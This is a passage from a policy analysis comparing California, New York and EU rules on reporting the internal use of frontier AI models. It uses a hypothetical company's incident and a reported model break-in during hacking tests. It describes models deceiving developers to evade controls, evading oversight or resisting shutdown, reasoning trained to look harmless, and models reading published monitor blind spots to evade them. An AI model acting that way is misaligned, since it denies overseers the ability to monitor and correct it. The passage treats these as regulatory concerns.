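- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

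A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. Most categories in the definition require actual harm, such as an injury caused by stolen weights or by loss of control. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

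Quillmoor's incident injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could apply. If the model sent the results openly, Quillmoor has nothing to report. If the model hid what it was doing, Quillmoor must decide whether this shows a higher risk of catastrophe and, if so, report the incident by 25 March.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in caused no known injuries, so it too would probably have to meet the deception rule. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive staff. But it is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires, so the most serious known incident of 2026 may have fallen outside the definition. If OpenAI did file a report, the public can't request it, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt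 from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the state must produce a yearly report on incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also narrowed the definitions of some incidents to cover only those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

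### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so Quillmoor's office there brings its model under the law.

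New York's RAISE Act imposes duties that closely resemble California's. Large developers must publish a framework that covers internal use and send confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines for these summaries. As in California, the public transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model.

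New York sets a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), the 72 hours start when the company has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has happened, even if it isn't certain. If Quillmoor had such grounds on 10 March, its report would be due on 13 March, probably before its engineers had worked out what went wrong. Anyone else can report a suspected incident to DIGIT, including an outside laboratory that receives results it never asked for.

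Large developers must also register with the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the portal is open and that OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DIGIT will issue annual reports, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, but the public has no right to a report on Quillmoor's model.

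### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers can comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and those that don't sign it must show compliance another way. For models released before the rules took effect, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

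These rules apply once a developer places a model on the market, so whether they cover a model that is never released is a matter of interpretation. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the Act, a model also counts as on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models used for real work are covered, because staff usually connect them to tools and company systems.

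However, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, explains that the model rules don't apply when a developer uses its own model only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only proves theorems might qualify, but one that writes the code for the next chatbot probably wouldn't. Under Recital 97, models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company would therefore have trouble using the exception for a leading research model.

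Signatories of the Code send the European AI Office two main documents. The framework describes in general terms how they manage risk. The Model Report is much more detailed and, as Delaney and colleagues point out, must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. Kwon and Casper think regulators would mainly get the framework for an internal model, because a Model Report is due only when a developer places the model on the market. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due too.

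The Code also requires developers to report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, even if they never release the model. Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Because Quillmoor's German staff use the model, the Act probably applies. If only its American staff used it, Quillmoor could argue that it had never put the model into service in the EU. The three laws would treat its four months of internal use like this:

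| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the model | Yes | Yes, because staff use it there | Probably, because staff use it there |
| Regular reporting | Confidential summary, normally every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | Framework, and arguably a Model Report |
| Incident of 10 March | Report by 25 March if it meets the deception rule | Report by 13 March if it meets the state's definition | Report within 2 to 15 days if serious |
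| What the public sees | A general framework | A general framework | At most, summaries of the documents |

Under all three, the public might never learn that the model existed.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

No federal law had overridden the state laws by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 intended to stop states from regulating AI separately, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge their laws. But the administration's March 2026 policy framework doesn't override state law, as National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* explains.

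Congress could still override state laws on how companies build AI models. A bipartisan House draft from June would do so for three years, and the office of one of its sponsors said it would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A companion bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to independent review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was still in committee and that its supporters hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the shape of federal AI policy is still unclear.

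A narrower federal bill would come closer to covering the July incidents. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a proposal requiring developers of designated models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days if a model tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if no one was hurt. Under that bill, Quillmoor would have had a much clearer duty to report than it has under SB 53.

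### Which gaps have closed since January 2026

Kwon and Casper's January 2026 paper identifies three gaps in how these laws and a proposed federal bill treat internal use. Some have narrowed since, but none has fully closed.

| Gap | What the paper found | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, and EU coverage depends on interpretation | Open |
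| Assessments that go out of date | Companies decide which changes to a model are big enough to reassess | Mostly open, though New York now sets quarterly deadlines |
| Regulators' lack of information | Regulators can't discover which internal models exist or check what companies tell them | Slightly narrower, through registration in New York and audits in Illinois |

DIGIT can make rules, so it could define "extensive" use without a new law. The definition could be based on how many staff use a model, how many hours it runs or how many systems it can change. Kwon and Casper suggest a threshold for the total computing power used to run the model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk.

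It matters who decides what counts as a big change, because small updates can add up to a large one without triggering a reassessment. Suppose a company reassesses its model only when a single update improves it by at least 10%, and each weekly update improves it by 3%. After 12 weeks, the model is 43% better than the version the company assessed (1.03¹² ≈ 1.43), but no update has reached the threshold. If the company compared each update with the last version it had assessed, the fourth would trigger a new assessment, since 1.03⁴ ≈ 1.13. A rule requiring this comparison would fix much of the problem without making companies reassess every week.

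The lack of information is harder to fix. New York's registry will list developers but not their internal models. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of whether companies comply with their safety obligations. This is the biggest improvement since the paper was published, but an auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework may still miss risks the framework leaves out. New York has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

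According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement of the California law will probably depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator who sees only a summary will rarely know that a statement is false.

### Four kinds of information

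The state laws leave companies a lot of freedom over what to put in a summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what to include. Its suggestions cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or making training data, even if customers can use the model too.

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
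|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones, its scores on research tasks, its share of computing power | Outsiders can see how far internal models are ahead | Rivals learn about strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Its tasks, how long it runs without supervision, how much of its work people review | Outsiders can judge how much damage a failure could do | Rivals learn how the company works |
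| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, and attempts to defeat it | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers can find them too |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, how staff report incidents | Outsiders can tell whether anyone is responsible | The company may look bad, or avoid examining itself |

To reduce these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose much the same approach in every category, with companies publishing a general account and giving the sensitive details to regulators or outside evaluators. For capabilities, the proposal also includes a short delay before disclosing which family a model belongs to, so that rivals don't get early notice of a new training run.

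The proposal would have companies start with four disclosures, which it describes as useful and easy to provide: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last figure would be especially informative about long-running models. If a company's agents make thousands of changes a week and people review 5% of them, a fault could pass into the next model without anyone seeing it. The percentage alone could mislead, though, since a quick glance and a day of careful checking would both count as review. The proposal would therefore also have companies report how they review the changes.

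A mathematician would not learn from any of the four how many problems a model had failed to solve. The laws and the proposals are about safety, so they do little for people who want to check a scientific result. AGMAI asks companies for prompts, costs and failures, but disclosing them is still voluntary.

### When a company should report

Delaney and colleagues propose a scheme meant to satisfy all three laws at once. A company would write a safety case, which is a structured argument that its use of a model is acceptably safe. For both a misbehaving model and a malicious employee, it would examine means, motive and opportunity, the headings METR used in its pilot. It would then decide when to report by asking three questions:

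1. Does the internal model pose a higher risk than anything the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes its aims harder to judge. If not, the company owes no more than the legal minimum.
2. Has something undermined the previous safety case, such as a jump in ability or a serious incident? If so, the company sends the regulator an update within 14 days. How much it covers depends on how much of the argument has failed.
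3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, a new one is due even if little has changed.

The 14-day rule matters because companies may use a model internally for less than a quarter before they release it. If a regulator gets reports every 90 days, and a model's arrival has nothing to do with those dates, the chance that a report falls due during *D* days of internal use is

D / 90, for D up to 90

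GPT-6 Astra was in internal use for at least 33 days before its release. If the period was exactly 33 days, there was about a 37% chance that a quarterly report would fall due during it, so a regulator relying on those reports would probably not have learned of the model before its release. A rule requiring a report within 14 days of the start of internal use would have given the regulator at least 19 days' notice.

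Under this scheme, Quillmoor would send a full safety case by mid-February, assuming the model is riskier than its products. It would send an update by 24 March if the incident had undermined the safety case's argument, which seems likely if the argument relied on the restriction. Nobody would have to settle whether the model had "deceived" anyone. Quillmoor would send a third report three months after the update if it was still reporting on internal use.

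Under the proposal, companies would also present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain anything they leave out. These are sensible requirements, because readers of a voluntary report otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

The standard for acceptable risk is more doubtful. Delaney and colleagues would ask whether internal use adds meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. Companies would not have to prove that a model is perfectly safe, but the test would get easier to pass as public models become more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company could similarly excuse weak governance by pointing to a competitor with worse governance. A fixed limit on total risk, reported alongside the comparison, would help with both problems.

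### Tracking progress towards self-improving AI

OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking of progress towards self-improving AI, meaning AI that can do the research needed to build better versions of itself. This would go further than the state laws, under which developers' summaries about internal use are confidential and cover only catastrophic risk. The incident-reporting bill would cover evidence that a model can speed up AI development on its own, but those reports would go to the Commerce Department.

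OpenAI's own research figures show why a company shouldn't choose the measures itself, since its agents' running time grew far faster than the measured pace of progress. Delaney and colleagues list several measures that would be harder to misread if every company reported them in the same way:

- the share of real software tasks in the company's own code that its model can complete
- the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability
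- the computing power spent on experiments designed by AI, compared with those designed by people
- spending on running AI for research, compared with researchers' salaries

The computing power needed to reach a given ability is probably the most informative measure, because it reflects results rather than activity. But it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI agents, such as a human researcher's good idea, so it needs to be read alongside the other measures.

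The main objection is that publishing such figures could make companies race. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company might speed up its research after seeing a rival shift computing power to internal work, and suggest publishing only broad summaries or giving exact figures to regulators. But companies already advertise how much their agents help them, and Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of how fast its AI was improving. A standard figure would add little to the pressure to race, and it would help legislators, who now have to compare numbers that companies chose for themselves.

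### Which facts about training could be public

Current law does little to make companies disclose how they trained an unreleased model. Signatories to the EU's Code commit to completing its standard form, which covers technical specifications and datasets, for models distributed within the EU. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but only for systems they make available to the public.

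Developers could disclose some facts that would help outsiders judge a model's safety without helping anyone copy it. One is which earlier model it came from, which OpenAI has left unclear for its maths models. Another is the total amount of computation used, which a company could publish as a range, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, so that rivals would get only a rough idea of its costs.

A third is whether training rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its raw reasoning. Such training can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while it does something else, which would make monitoring much less reliable. Delaney and colleagues note at least two incidents in which Anthropic trained models this way by accident, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic disclosed that it was unsure how much the Mythos Preview incident had changed the model's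 reasoning. Disclosing such a mistake gives competitors nothing useful, except perhaps how to avoid it, and anyone relying on the model's reasoning needs to know about it.

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep reward signals and detailed training tasks secret. But the signals and tasks can contain faults, as OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed. An outside evaluator could check for faults and publish whether it found any, without publishing the rewards.

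Details of safeguards should also stay confidential. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods that shape a model's behaviour, which companies can usually describe in public, from monitors and filters, whose details could help someone evade them. Delaney and colleagues would put information about malicious employees in a separate confidential annex, since a spy could use a list of who has access and how the company watches them. They also point out that a misbehaving model might read what the company publishes. A description of a monitor's blind spots could therefore help the model evade it.

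It is harder to say whether anything is too sensitive for a regulator. The proposed federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and model weights. Their paper treats leaks as a legitimate concern, and giving the government a copy of the weights would create another copy that a hostile state could steal. Delaney and colleagues argue, however, that developers should not withhold important safety information from a regulator with the proper legal authority solely because it is confidential.

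For weights and complete training code, both sides could accept inspection without copying. An inspector could run tests and read files on the company's computers, and leave with only the findings. This would be slower, and the company would have some control over what the inspector saw. But a regulator almost never needs a copy of the weights to decide whether a model is safe to use, so a general right to copy them seems hard to justify.

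### Developers' objections

Companies may object that frequent reports take time from people who would otherwise work on safety. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide who reports on them. After that, it can reuse tests it already runs. They didn't estimate the amount of work, so this is only a reasonable guess. Delaney and colleagues would also let a company largely repeat its previous report if little had changed.

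A more troubling objection is that companies will avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose. SB 53 may encourage this, because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, and a company that assesses less has less to summarise. Charnock and colleagues reply that confidential review makes companies more open. Confidentiality eases a company's fear of embarrassment, but not its fear that the regulator will act on the findings. A rule listing the assessments every company must carry out would address the problem more directly.

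AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, rather than the fixed safety rules some would prefer, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That argument is sound, but reports are useful only if someone can assess them. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting can't replace technical safeguards or capable regulators.

It also cannot prevent a company from misleading people. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later expose them. That is plausible for a published framework, but less so for a confidential summary that only a few officials read. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it is a weak deterrent on its own.

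Regulators could check a few of the confidential summaries against the evidence behind them. SB 53 already requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. If that requirement also covered the test results and incident logs behind the confidential summaries, an inspector could pick a summary at random and check its accuracy, perhaps long after the company had retired the model.
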